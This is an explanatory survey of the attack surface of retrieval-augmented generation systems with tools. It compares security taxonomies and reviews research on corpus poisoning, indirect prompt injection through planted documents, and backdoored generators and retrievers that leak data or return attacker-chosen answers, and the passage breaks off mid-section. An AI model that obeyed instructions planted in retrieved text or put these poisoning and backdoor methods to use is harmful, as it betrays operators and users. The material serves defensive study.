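# Mapping the attack surface of retrieval-augmented generation systems with tools

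## What are the parts of the system, and who can reach them?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a language model receives passages from an external store before it answers a question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A language model on its own works only from its trained parameters and what the user types. A RAG system adds a collection of documents, which the owner can update without retraining the model. Companies therefore use RAG to answer questions from private files, recent news or specialist records. Many of these systems also let the model call software tools that search the web, query a database or send an email.

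Each addition also gives an outsider a new way into the system. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can steer an answer by changing what the system retrieves, without touching the model or the visible prompt. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or take information from it. To map that surface, security engineers need to know who can write to each component and who can read from it.

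### One query, from document to answer

Before an assistant can answer employees' questions at a mid-sized company, software collects documents such as the staff handbook, an internal wiki and perhaps some guides from suppliers. It extracts the text and splits it into passages. Short passages make it easier to find the one relevant sentence but can lose the context that explains it, while long passages keep the context but include irrelevant material. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure for quickly finding the embeddings closest to a given one. The indexed documents form the knowledge base.

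When an employee types a question, the embedding model converts that too, and the retriever compares it with the stored passages. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as follows:

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Here q is the query, D is the knowledge base of N passages, and E is the encoder that produces embeddings. The function σ measures the similarity between two embeddings, usually as their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them, and Topₖ keeps the k passages with the highest scores.

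Suppose the employee asks how many days of leave a new starter gets, and the encoder returns (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The knowledge base holds three passages:

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|
| A. New employees receive 22 days of annual leave. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
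| B. Staff request leave through the HR portal. | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| C. The canteen closes at three on Fridays. | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

With k = 2, the retriever returns A and B. If nobody removed last year's handbook page, which gives a different number of days and scores 0.94, it pushes B out and the model receives two contradictory figures. The formula does not include a passage's author, date or truth, or the identity of the person asking, so other software has to perform any checks on these.

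Many systems add a reranker at this point. The retriever fetches a large set of candidates, and a slower model compares each one more closely with the query and reorders them. Assembly software then builds the context, which is all the text given at once to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a diagram of a financial assistant's context. It contains the operator's instructions, an earlier question about a firm's net income and its answer, a new question about cash flow, and two documents from the store. Tran and colleagues write the last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the generator, P the instruction prompt and y the response.

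The response usually goes to a screen, but Vassilev and colleagues note that some applications insert model output into a web page or use it to build a command that runs without human supervision.

### The tool loop and memory

A plain RAG system typically answers after a single retrieval step, while a system with tools runs a loop. The generator may produce a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Software outside the model parses the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The generator then runs again on the longer context and produces another tool call or a final answer. Software that works this way is called an agent.

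If the employee asks the assistant to book a week off and tell the team, the first pass might retrieve the leave rules, the second query a calendar and the third send an email. By the third pass the context contains calendar entries as well as handbook passages, and some entries may include notes from people outside the company who sent invitations. So the loop takes in text that the operator never vetted, and it lets the model's output have effects beyond the conversation. Those effects call for a different kind of permission. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which covers the data a system may reach, from action control, which covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Action control applies at the moment of action. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read the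 calendar may still need to be barred from emailing its contents.

The context normally ends with the session, unless the system saves part of it. Many assistants store facts about a user or summaries of past conversations and insert them into later contexts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious or mistaken memory can affect future sessions, and that a bug that mixes one user's memories with another's can become a privacy breach.

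Some designs also write to the knowledge base. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) presents a system that adds its own distilled text to the searchable store. Its designers acknowledge that errors in the distillation may persist and affect future queries. They keep the added text in a separate index so people can inspect it and roll it back. This is a sensible precaution because the retriever could not easily distinguish a machine-written summary in the main index from any other passage.

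### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two as essential. Outside documents cross the first when they enter the store. An attacker may have written them, and because they stay in the store, one upload can affect many queries long afterwards. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the context, where their wording can directly influence the answer. Because the generator receives data and instructions in one stream of text, a passage may even act as an instruction.

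A check at the first boundary does not make the second one safe. Information about where a passage came from tends to get lost between the two. The *Lifecycle* survey calls for research on retrieval systems that preserve provenance through embedding and context assembly instead of dropping it at the search step. In the leave example, the context may contain the sentence about 22 days with no sign of whether it came from the HR department or from a wiki page that anyone in the building can edit.

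The first boundary is more exposed in some deployments than in others. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes many RAG deployments as fairly closed, with a fixed collection, sources known in advance and limited write access. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) instead assumes in its tests that several parties can write to the knowledge base, as happens when a system takes in a wiki, a web crawl or documents that users submit. It also notes that FAISS, a popular library for similarity search, doesn't track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding system must enforce ownership and write permissions. Both kinds of deployment are realistic, but an attack rate measured on an open store is weak evidence about a closed one until someone shows how the attacker gets write access there.

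Nouyep and colleagues treat ingestion as a setting with three values: internal sources only, authenticated contributors, or open sources. In their risk catalogue, internal-only ingestion makes four risks less likely, including corpus poisoning, but eliminates none of them. This seems right, because employees can turn hostile, outsiders can steal employees' accounts, and staff often paste text from the web into internal pages.

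There are also smaller crossings. User queries come from people the operator may not know. Tool results come from other systems, and tool calls go out to them, often with the operator's credentials. The model files usually come from another company.

### Who can write and who can read

The table gives the usual position for each component. Individual deployments differ, sometimes a lot.

| Component | Who can normally write to it | Who can normally read from it |
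|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Their authors and editors; for web pages, anyone who controls the page | Anyone with access at the source |
| Passages and index | Ingestion software and administrators; indirectly, every author of a source document | Retriever and administrators; indirectly, users, through the answers |
| Embedding model, reranker and generator | Developers and anyone who fine-tunes the model; indirectly, contributors to its training data | The developer and host; everyone, if the parameters are public |
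| Operator's instructions | The operator | The operator and the generator |
| Query | The user | The operator and, if a separate company runs the model, that company |
| Context | Assembly software, which combines text from all the other sources | The generator and its host |
| Tools and their results | The tool's owner and whoever supplies its data | The generator, through the context |
| Memory | The system, from conversations and tool results; sometimes the user | Later sessions, ideally only those of the same user |
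| Answer | The generator | The user and any software that processes the output |

Outsiders seldom have an account on the index server, but they can reach the index indirectly. Nouyep and colleagues treat preprocessing and indexing as internal modules with no attack surface of their own, but note that attackers can still target them through entry points further upstream. For example, a supplier who uploads a guide determines part of what the index contains without ever logging in to it, so a list of accounts and passwords would miss that route.

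People may also be able to read documents they don't have permission to open. An index usually stores the text of each passage beside its embedding, so anyone who can copy the index also gets the text of the documents. Users can see restricted text without copying the index if the retriever searches everything under one account with broad access. An employee who can't open the salary folder might then receive a passage from it in an answer because the retriever ranked it as relevant to their question.

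### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineering traditionally sorts harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, so a salary passage leaked by the leave assistant violates it. Integrity means that data and behaviour are not changed without authorisation, so a false figure planted in the wiki violates it. Availability means that legitimate users can get service when they need it, so a document that makes the assistant refuse every question about leave violates it. Xu and colleagues caution that a violation of any of the three can escalate from a wrong or leaked answer into an unsafe action, which is a larger worry once the system has tools.

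Vassilev and colleagues label the first property "privacy" because research on attacks against machine learning has used that word both for secrets about the model and for personal data in its outputs. They also add a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

Research has focused on risks to integrity and confidentiality. Of the 41 risks in the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, 20 concern integrity alone, 17 confidentiality alone and one availability alone, while three span several properties. These counts cover risks that researchers have described and do not show that outages are rare, so an operator whose staff depend on the assistant should probably not assume that they are.

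### What an attacker controls, knows and changes

The most useful part of NIST's 2025 taxonomy for this purpose is its list of four capabilities, which describes attackers by what they can control. (A successor is on the way. In November NIST (2026) published a draft that concentrates on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December.)

An attacker with training data control can insert or modify some of the examples from which a model learns, as in data poisoning. In the leave assistant, these examples could be the web text used to train the generator, or the pairs of questions and passages the company uses to tune its retriever. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters. The attacker may gain this control through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer released the parameters openly, and may then offer an altered model for others to use.

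Resource control is control over documents, web pages and other material that the system takes in at run time. An attacker needs it for indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or operator hides instructions in that material. The last capability, query access, is the ability to send the system questions and see its answers. It supports attacks by the user, including attempts to extract the operator's instructions or, in a RAG system, text from the knowledge base. Some services also return the probabilities of the generated words, which gives an attacker more information.

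RAG makes resource control much easier to get. An attacker usually needs an insider or a compromised supplier to tamper with a commercial model's parameters. With an employee account, the attacker can edit a wiki page, and with an email address, they can get text into a mailbox that the assistant searches.

Attackers differ in what they know about the system as well as in what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and works through the ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and justify assuming a white-box attacker as a way to test defences against the worst case. In *TriShieldRAG*, the black-box attacker knows the target question and can write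 to the knowledge base, but doesn't know the retriever's design or the generator's parameters. The white-box attacker also knows the embedding model. In practice, a black-box attacker can come close to having this knowledge, because many companies use publicly available embedding models, and an attacker who guesses which one can study it.

The remaining distinction is between training-time and inference-time attacks. A training-time attack changes a model's parameters, through its training data or the model file. An inference-time attack targets the system while it is in use and leaves the parameters unchanged. Corpus poisoning means planting content in the knowledge base so that the system retrieves it and gives a distorted answer. It is an inference-time attack, despite the similarity of its name to data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues list it under indirect prompt injection. Poisoning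 the examples that train the retriever is a training-time attack, although the effect may look the same to the employee who gets the wrong answer.

After a training-time attack, the operator has to work out which model was compromised, then replace or retrain it. A planted document is easier to deal with because an administrator can delete it. However, deletion does not end its influence if the system has already copied the content into memory or written a summary of it back to the knowledge base.

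## How do published frameworks divide the attack surface?

Engineers, auditors and researchers need shared names for attacks as well as a list of who can reach each component. Six published frameworks have names for attacks that apply to RAG systems. Some describe the attacker, some list risks and techniques, and the most recent follow the RAG pipeline component by component. As a result, they can label the same planted document quite differently.

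### Describing the attacker

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST provides a common vocabulary for attacks on all kinds of machine learning, from image classifiers to chatbots. It classifies attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal and required capabilities.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, had a narrower aim, which was to define attacks on RAG in mathematical terms. They describe an adversary by two properties: access to the inside of the models, and prior knowledge of the training data or the knowledge base. Combining these gives four types:

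- An unaware observer can only send queries and read the answers.
- An aware observer has the same access but already knows some of the data, perhaps through a leak.
- An unaware insider can inspect internals such as the retriever's parameters and the stored embeddings, but doesn't know the data.
- An aware insider has both advantages and is the strongest of the four.

Whether an aware observer is more dangerous than an unaware insider depends on what the attacker wants. "Insider" refers to access to the models, not employment, so an employee who has read the staff handbook but can only type questions into the leave assistant is an aware observer.

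Arzanipour and colleagues then define three attacks: membership inference, leakage of retrieved text, and poisoning. For poisoning, the attacker adds a set of documents D_poi to the knowledge base D, which gives D′ = D ∪ D_poi. The attack succeeds on a target query q* if

R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

An attack meets this definition if the retriever R returns at least one planted document. In the leave example, a planted passage that lists 12 days for new employees and scores 0.94 would meet it by ranking second. But the correct passage, at 0.96, would still rank first, and the generator might well answer 22. Because this kind of attack works only if a planted document is retrieved, a success rate that counts retrievals is at least as high as one that counts wrong answers.

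The definition also assumes that the attacker can add documents, but neither of the two properties covers this ability. An aware insider who can read every parameter may be unable to upload a file, while an unaware observer with a supplier account may be able to. NIST's resource control capability does cover the ability to add documents.

### Ranking risks and listing techniques

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, is known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in various kinds of software. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new list for language model applications, aimed at developers, architects and security teams deciding what to fix first. The table compares the new order, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, with the 2025 order, which Nouyep and colleagues used to test their own catalogue.

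| Risk | 2026 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

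Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Unbounded consumption covers runaway costs and exhausted computing capacity.

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. The 2026 edition also used incident records. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers then found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort, leaving about one in seven uncategorised. The practitioners' vote remained the main basis for the ranking, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

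The vote and the incident records differed most on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked it first for the third time, although relatively few incidents were recorded. Invicti noted in its headline that the top risk almost missed the list. One plausible reason for the low count is that prompt injection is a means of attack, while incidents may be recorded by their outcome. If hidden instructions make an assistant email a customer file to a stranger, the person who records the incident may call it a data leak. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the attack is rare. The vote and the records agreed best on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026).

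The ranks may also mislead readers about RAG because they cover language model applications of every kind. Vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry closest to RAG, ranked ninth overall, but they could rank much higher among RAG systems alone, since an application without an index can't have them.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Security teams can use MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) to describe an attack step by step or to plan a test. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the things an attacker is trying to achieve, from reconnaissance to impact. Under each tactic there are techniques, which are ways of achieving it. Entries about RAG appear under several tactics:

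- Reconnaissance includes finding out which sources a system indexes.
- Resource development includes writing content for the system to retrieve.
- Persistence, which means keeping a foothold, includes RAG Poisoning.
- Defence evasion includes disguising part of one document as a separate search result.
- Credential access includes retrieving passwords that staff left in internal documents.
- Collection includes using the assistant to gather data from the knowledge base.

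The entries on agents are more detailed and cover manipulation of an agent's memory, configuration and tools. In July 2026 MITRE divided tool poisoning into three parts, according to whether the malicious content is in the tool's description, code or responses. It separates these from cases where a legitimate tool, working as intended, returns malicious data. The distinction affects the fix, because an operator can remove a poisoned tool but may need to keep a calendar tool that sometimes returns a malicious invitation.

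MITRE also grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where realized means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. RAG Poisoning is graded as demonstrated. Sending data out through an agent's tools and destroying data through them are both graded as realized. The grades don't measure how often a technique is used.

### Following the pipeline

The survey by Xu and colleagues organises 135 studies by a scheme called SLOT, for surface, layer, objective and target. Researchers can use it to compare attacks, defences and benchmarks that would otherwise be hard to relate. It has four attack surfaces, and for each one a defence layer at the same point in the pipeline:

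- S1 is the poisoning of knowledge before retrieval. L1 consists of integrity and provenance checks on the knowledge base, and of cleaning it up afterwards.
- S2 is the manipulation of the query, the ranking or the retriever. L2 hardens retrieval, for example by filtering the candidates.
- S3 is the exploitation of retrieved text once it is in the context. L3 isolates that text or makes the generator more robust to it.
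- S4 is the extraction of private knowledge. L4 consists of access control and other protections for confidentiality.

The objective is integrity (O1), availability (O2) or confidentiality (O3). The target is T1 if the attacker has chosen specific queries or records in advance, and T2 if the attack is meant to work across unknown future queries or to recover unknown content. A false passage aimed at one question about leave is T1, while a set of passages meant to distort the answer to any question about the company's benefits is T2.

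A defence's layer number shows where it acts, and defences outside L1 can also counter S1 attacks. For example, RobustRAG limits the damage from planted passages by how it combines answers after retrieval, so Xu and colleagues place it in L3. An operator who can't control who writes to a public wiki may have to rely on the later layers.

Nouyep and colleagues divide the pipeline more finely, into eleven modules, eight of which have a surface that attackers can reach directly. Their meta-model sets rules for linking seven kinds of entry: RAG type, surface, attack, weakness, risk, mitigation and harm. A security engineer can trace from a component to what could go wrong, or from a harm back to how an attacker could get in. They can also filter the risks for a particular deployment.

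| Module | Attack surface |
|---|---|
| M1, document acquisition | S-DOC |
| M2, preprocessing | None |
| M3, vector indexing | None |
| M3.graph, knowledge-graph indexing | S-GRAPH |
| M3.multi, encoding of images and other non-text content | S-MULTI |
| M4, the step before retrieval | S-QUERY |
| M5, retrieval | S-RETR |
| M6, the step between retrieval and generation | None |
| M7, generation | S-GEN |
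| Conversational memory | S-MEM |
| Agentic orchestration, which lets the system carry out actions | S-ORCH |

The graph and multimodal modules apply only to systems that use those kinds of data, and memory and orchestration are optional.

Nouyep and colleagues filled this structure with material from 43 publications. Their catalogue covers three RAG types (textual, graph-based and multimodal) and contains 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations. Poisoning accounts for 16 of the attacks, exfiltration for 11, inference for five, injection for four and degradation for two. Of the mitigations, 43 prevent attacks, 20 detect them and nine respond to them. Five risks have no mitigation.

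One chain shows how the links work:

1. A system that acquires documents has module M1, which exposes the surface S-DOC.
2. S-DOC enables corpus poisoning. The rules allow this link only if at least one publication documents the way in.
3. Corpus poisoning exploits CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity. The number comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses.
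4. The attack generates risk R8, and the asset affected is the corpus.
5. R8 harms integrity.
6. Eleven mitigations reduce the likelihood or impact of R8.

The weakness is the least informative link in this chain. Fourteen of the 16 poisoning attacks map only to CWE-345, so an engineer who sorts the catalogue by weakness will find very different attacks grouped together. Nouyep and colleagues attribute this to CWE having few entries for flaws specific to machine learning. They also acknowledge that one person extracted the catalogue's entries from the publications, and that nobody measured whether a second person would have made the same choices.

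### One poisoned document, six labels

Suppose a supplier with permission to upload guides adds a page to the leave assistant's knowledge base. The page falsely says that new employees get 12 days of leave, but it contains no instructions to the model.

| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Deployment stage, integrity, resource control; listed under indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10 | Data and model poisoning; arguably also supply chain, and vector and embedding weaknesses |
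| ATLAS | RAG Poisoning, under persistence |
| SLOT | S1, O1, T1 |
| Meta-model | S-DOC, corpus poisoning, CWE-345, R8, integrity |
| Formal threat model | Data poisoning by an observer; successful once the retriever returns the page |

OWASP's list is the least definite about where R8 belongs. Nouyep and colleagues mapped their catalogue to the 2025 edition and placed R8 under three of the ten entries, all of which are still on the 2026 list. This overlap does little harm in a checklist, because an engineer who reads any of the three will find the problem, but it causes more trouble in statistics, where two analysts could file the same incident under different entries.

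NIST's label is odd for another reason, since the supplier's page contains no hidden instructions. Its place there reflects the attacker's capability, resource control.

If the supplier adds a sentence to the page telling the assistant to refuse questions about sick pay, the NIST heading stays the same, but the page now falls under prompt injection, the top-ranked risk on OWASP's list. In ATLAS, it is still RAG Poisoning, but it now also counts as indirect prompt injection, under the execution tactic. In the meta-model, the entry for indirect injection lists the surface as S-GEN instead of S-DOC and the affected asset as the output instead of the corpus.

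In SLOT, the page stays in S1 because Xu and colleagues classify an attack by the first point in the pipeline where it acts. They treat published attacks that plant commands in a corpus the same way. As a result, only one of the 64 attack papers in their survey has S3 as its main surface. Anyone using that figure to gauge interest in malicious retrieved instructions would badly underestimate it. Counts of "injection" or "poisoning" papers from different surveys can't be compared without checking how each survey classifies attacks.

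The label can also depend on how the software is connected. If an agent reaches the supplier's page through a search tool, the page also fits the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, whose description mentions knowledge bases and search indexes. MITRE grades that technique as feasible, one step below RAG Poisoning, although the supplier has done the same thing in both cases.

### Does the attack belong to training or to inference?

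The schemes also appear to disagree about when the supplier's attack happens. NIST places it in the deployment stage, while SLOT places it before retrieval. OWASP's list groups it with tampering with training data. A separate OWASP guide, *Development-time threats*, discusses retrieved data in its chapter on development. It explains that training data is usually present only during development, and treats material retrieved for a prompt as an exception. ATLAS puts both RAG Poisoning and the poisoning of training data under persistence, which describes what the attacker gains rather than when the attack happens.

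Most of this disagreement is about which event marks the time of the attack. The supplier might upload the page in March, the ingestion software might index it that night, and an employee might get the wrong answer in June. None of these steps changes a model's parameters. The page enters the system before retrieval and takes effect at inference, so both labels are correct. Arzanipour and colleagues also reach NIST's view, but from their definition of poisoning, which leaves the retriever and the generator unmodified.

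NIST's dividing line is probably the most useful for an operator because attacks on either side of it need different repairs. How a company classifies an attack can also affect who does the work. If it classifies planted documents as a training data problem, it may assign the repair to a machine learning team that has no control over the wiki.

Backdoored retrievers are harder to classify. An attacker creates one by tampering with the retriever's training, so under NIST's taxonomy the attack belongs to the training stage. Xu and colleagues put *Backdoored Retrievers* in S1 and *TrojanRAG* in S2, although both attacks depend on a compromised retriever. The meta-model does not include the training process among its eight surfaces. An engineer who used only the pipeline schemes could easily check every document without checking where the embedding model came from.

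### Gaps in coverage

The clearest gap in the RAG-specific schemes is training-time attacks. SLOT includes a compromised model only if the threat depends on external knowledge, and the formal threat model has no training-time attacks. Nouyep and colleagues rate their coverage of OWASP's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning as full, but they link the entry only to the document surface, so the rating is too generous for the part about models. NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's list and ATLAS all cover training-time attacks.

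SLOT also leaves out jailbreaks that a user types directly and private data that a model memorised in training. This makes sense for a survey of retrieval, because neither needs a knowledge base. A deployed assistant is still exposed to both, so its operator has to add them from a more general scheme.

Availability gets little attention in the RAG schemes. Arzanipour and colleagues define no attack that makes a system refuse or fail. The meta-model includes degradation attacks, but Nouyep and colleagues excluded unbounded consumption because they considered it a problem of language models in general. That risk has since risen from tenth to sixth place on OWASP's list. Operators whose agents can call paid services in a loop have good reason to include it.

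The formal threat model by Arzanipour and colleagues is best described as covering confidentiality and one kind of attack on integrity. Nouyep and colleagues describe it as limited to confidentiality, but Arzanipour and colleagues list false and harmful answers as aims of poisoning, and those are violations of integrity.

The schemes differ more in how they cover tools. SLOT places attacks on an agent's memory in S1 but has no surface for tool calls. The meta-model has one, S-ORCH, but the catalogue lists no attacks under it. All 43 publications behind the catalogue had to concern RAG, which explains the gap, so it is not evidence that orchestration is safe. OWASP's list covers tools mainly through excessive agency. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that the foundation publishes a separate top ten for autonomous systems. Of the six schemes, ATLAS has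 the most detailed entries on tools.

ATLAS is also better suited to multi-step attacks, because an analyst can assign a technique to each step. Nouyep and colleagues model attacks one at a time and note that real adversaries may chain them. However, ATLAS does not show where in the RAG pipeline each technique applies, and its links to defences are incomplete. For example, D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page for the *RAG Poisoning* entry, but the page lists no related artifacts yet, so it does not connect the attack to any countermeasure.

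An engineer will therefore usually need more than one scheme. OWASP says its 2026 list comes with mappings to NIST's frameworks, ATLAS and the weakness enumeration, which make it easier to move between them. Nouyep and colleagues have left mapping their attacks to ATLAS for future work.

None of the schemes gives the probability that a particular system will suffer a particular attack. OWASP's incident records come closest, but they include only reported failures, not the number of applications in use or unsuccessful attacks. A risk can also move up the list because more people deploy the feature it affects, even if each deployment is as safe as before.

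## What can be compromised during training?

A typical RAG system contains at least two trained models, and the company that runs it may not have trained any of them. The leave assistant might combine a generator from a large AI company, an embedding model from a public repository and a reranker from a third supplier. Each model arrives as a set of weights (its trained parameters).

| Trained part | Who usually supplies the weights | Where the training data usually comes from |
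|---|---|---|
| Generator | An AI company, as a download or an online service | Public web text, then example answers from staff, contractors and other models |
| Embedding model | A company, university or individual; the operator may fine-tune it | Pairs of questions and relevant passages, from public datasets or the operator's records |
| Reranker | The same kinds of supplier | Similar pairs, with labels for relevance |
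| Tool-use model | An AI company, or a third party that fine-tunes an open model | Example conversations that include tool calls |

Whoever publishes the weights can shape everything the model does. People who contribute training data have less control, but there are many more of them, including strangers with web pages and contractors who write example answers. Developers add to their exposure when they download a retriever that somebody else has trained, which is common because training one is expensive (Xu, Hua and Xiao, *Backdoor in the Loop*, 2026).

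### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. During training, software adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs move closer to those in the examples. If some of the examples pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen behaviour and the rest are ordinary, the model can learn both:

M(x) = the normal output, if τ is not in x
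M(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if τ is in x

Here M is the model, x its input and τ the trigger, which may be a rare string, a common word, a topic or even a type of grammatical mistake. A backdoored generator writes something it shouldn't, a backdoored retriever returns the wrong passages, and a backdoored tool-use model makes an extra tool call. The trigger doesn't have to come from the user. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called BALD, in which the attacker fine-tunes the generator to behave unsafely when a retrieved passage contains the trigger. (Other attacks imitate a backdoor with planted documents alone and leave every model unchanged.)

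An ordinary accuracy test averages over many questions, and few of them will contain the trigger. If r is the share that do, then

average score = (1 − r) × clean score + r × triggered score

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested one backdoored retriever on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need evidence from several documents. The system's F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. If one in 1,000 test questions happened to contain the trigger, the average score would fall by 0.03 points. If one in 20 did, it would fall by 1.4 points, which is about the gap between this retriever and the clean original on questions without the trigger. A good benchmark score is therefore almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

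In all the studies below, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The success rates measure how well a backdoor works once somebody has installed the model, not how many backdoored models are in use.

### Generators

Researchers used to assess the danger of poisoned web text by assuming that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of a generator's training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so that percentage soon amounts to more than anyone could plausibly plant.

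In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training documents (100, 250 or 500). The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure.

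The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of text for its size, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, yet the effect was similar. The effect depended far more on the number of documents than on their share. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

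This is good evidence that larger models don't need proportionally more poison, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant. The largest current models are far bigger, and a developer's filters might remove some of the pages. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than, for example, misusing a particular tool. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

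Fine-tuning gives an attacker a smaller dataset to tamper with and a chance to train the model to leak retrieved documents, a behaviour specific to RAG. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add examples to the fine-tuning data and later query the finished system, but who knows nothing about the retriever or the knowledge base. When 5% of the data was poisoned, Gemma-2B-IT repeated retrieved text in 94.1% of attempts on average across four medical datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so more than 98% of the time on three of the datasets but only 30.6% on the fourth, PubMedQA.

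Ordinary prompt injection, in which Gemma was instructed to reveal its context, worked in no more than 1% of attempts. Fine-tuning on a narrow task often made the other models less likely to follow such instructions too. But the fine-tuning data can also contain the backdoor, so a specialised model that resists ordinary prompt injection is not necessarily safer.

These were small models from 2024, and a filter can easily notice copying of whole passages. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later studied a generator that leaks documents in a disguised form, which the attacker can turn back into readable text. It tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on medical conversations, company emails and source code. Between 58% and 100% of extractions succeeded. Three detection methods lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, compared with as much as 100 points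 for word-for-word copying.

These results assume an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and, by default, poisons 40% of the data, a share that an outside contributor could hardly arrange. The success rates for code also overstate the leak. Chen and colleagues count an extraction as successful if its score for overlap with the retrieved documents exceeds 0.5, but on source code, clean models passed this threshold 40% to 44% of the time with no attack, presumably because a good answer often resembles the retrieved code.

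### Retrievers

A backdoored retriever changes which passages the generator receives without changing the generator itself. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an early example in which grammatical errors in a query caused the retriever to return the attacker's passages. The attack required the victim to adopt the compromised retriever and the attacker to get those passages into the knowledge base.

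*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) met both conditions by assuming that the attacker publishes a complete package, with a retriever and a knowledge base that already contains the attacker's texts. The attacker needs no access to the generator. The experiments covered three retrievers, four generators of about 7 billion parameters and some larger ones, including GPT-4. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the generator Vicuna gave exactly the attacker's answer to 90% of triggered questions, compared with 5% when it used a clean package. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 39.3% with the backdoored package and 42.0% with the clean one. A careful developer might investigate that drop, but on another dataset the backdoored package scored slightly higher than the clean one. The tests covered only questions with definite answers, and the results don't apply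 to systems that search the open web.

In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) assumed that the victim fine-tunes a retriever on the attacker's dataset and indexes one planted document containing instructions for the generator. The trigger was a topic, either Alzheimer's disease or nutrition, so innocent users would trigger the backdoor by asking about it. They used a medical collection of 3,633 documents and a general one of more than five million. In the table, precision is the share of ordinary queries for which the top result was relevant.

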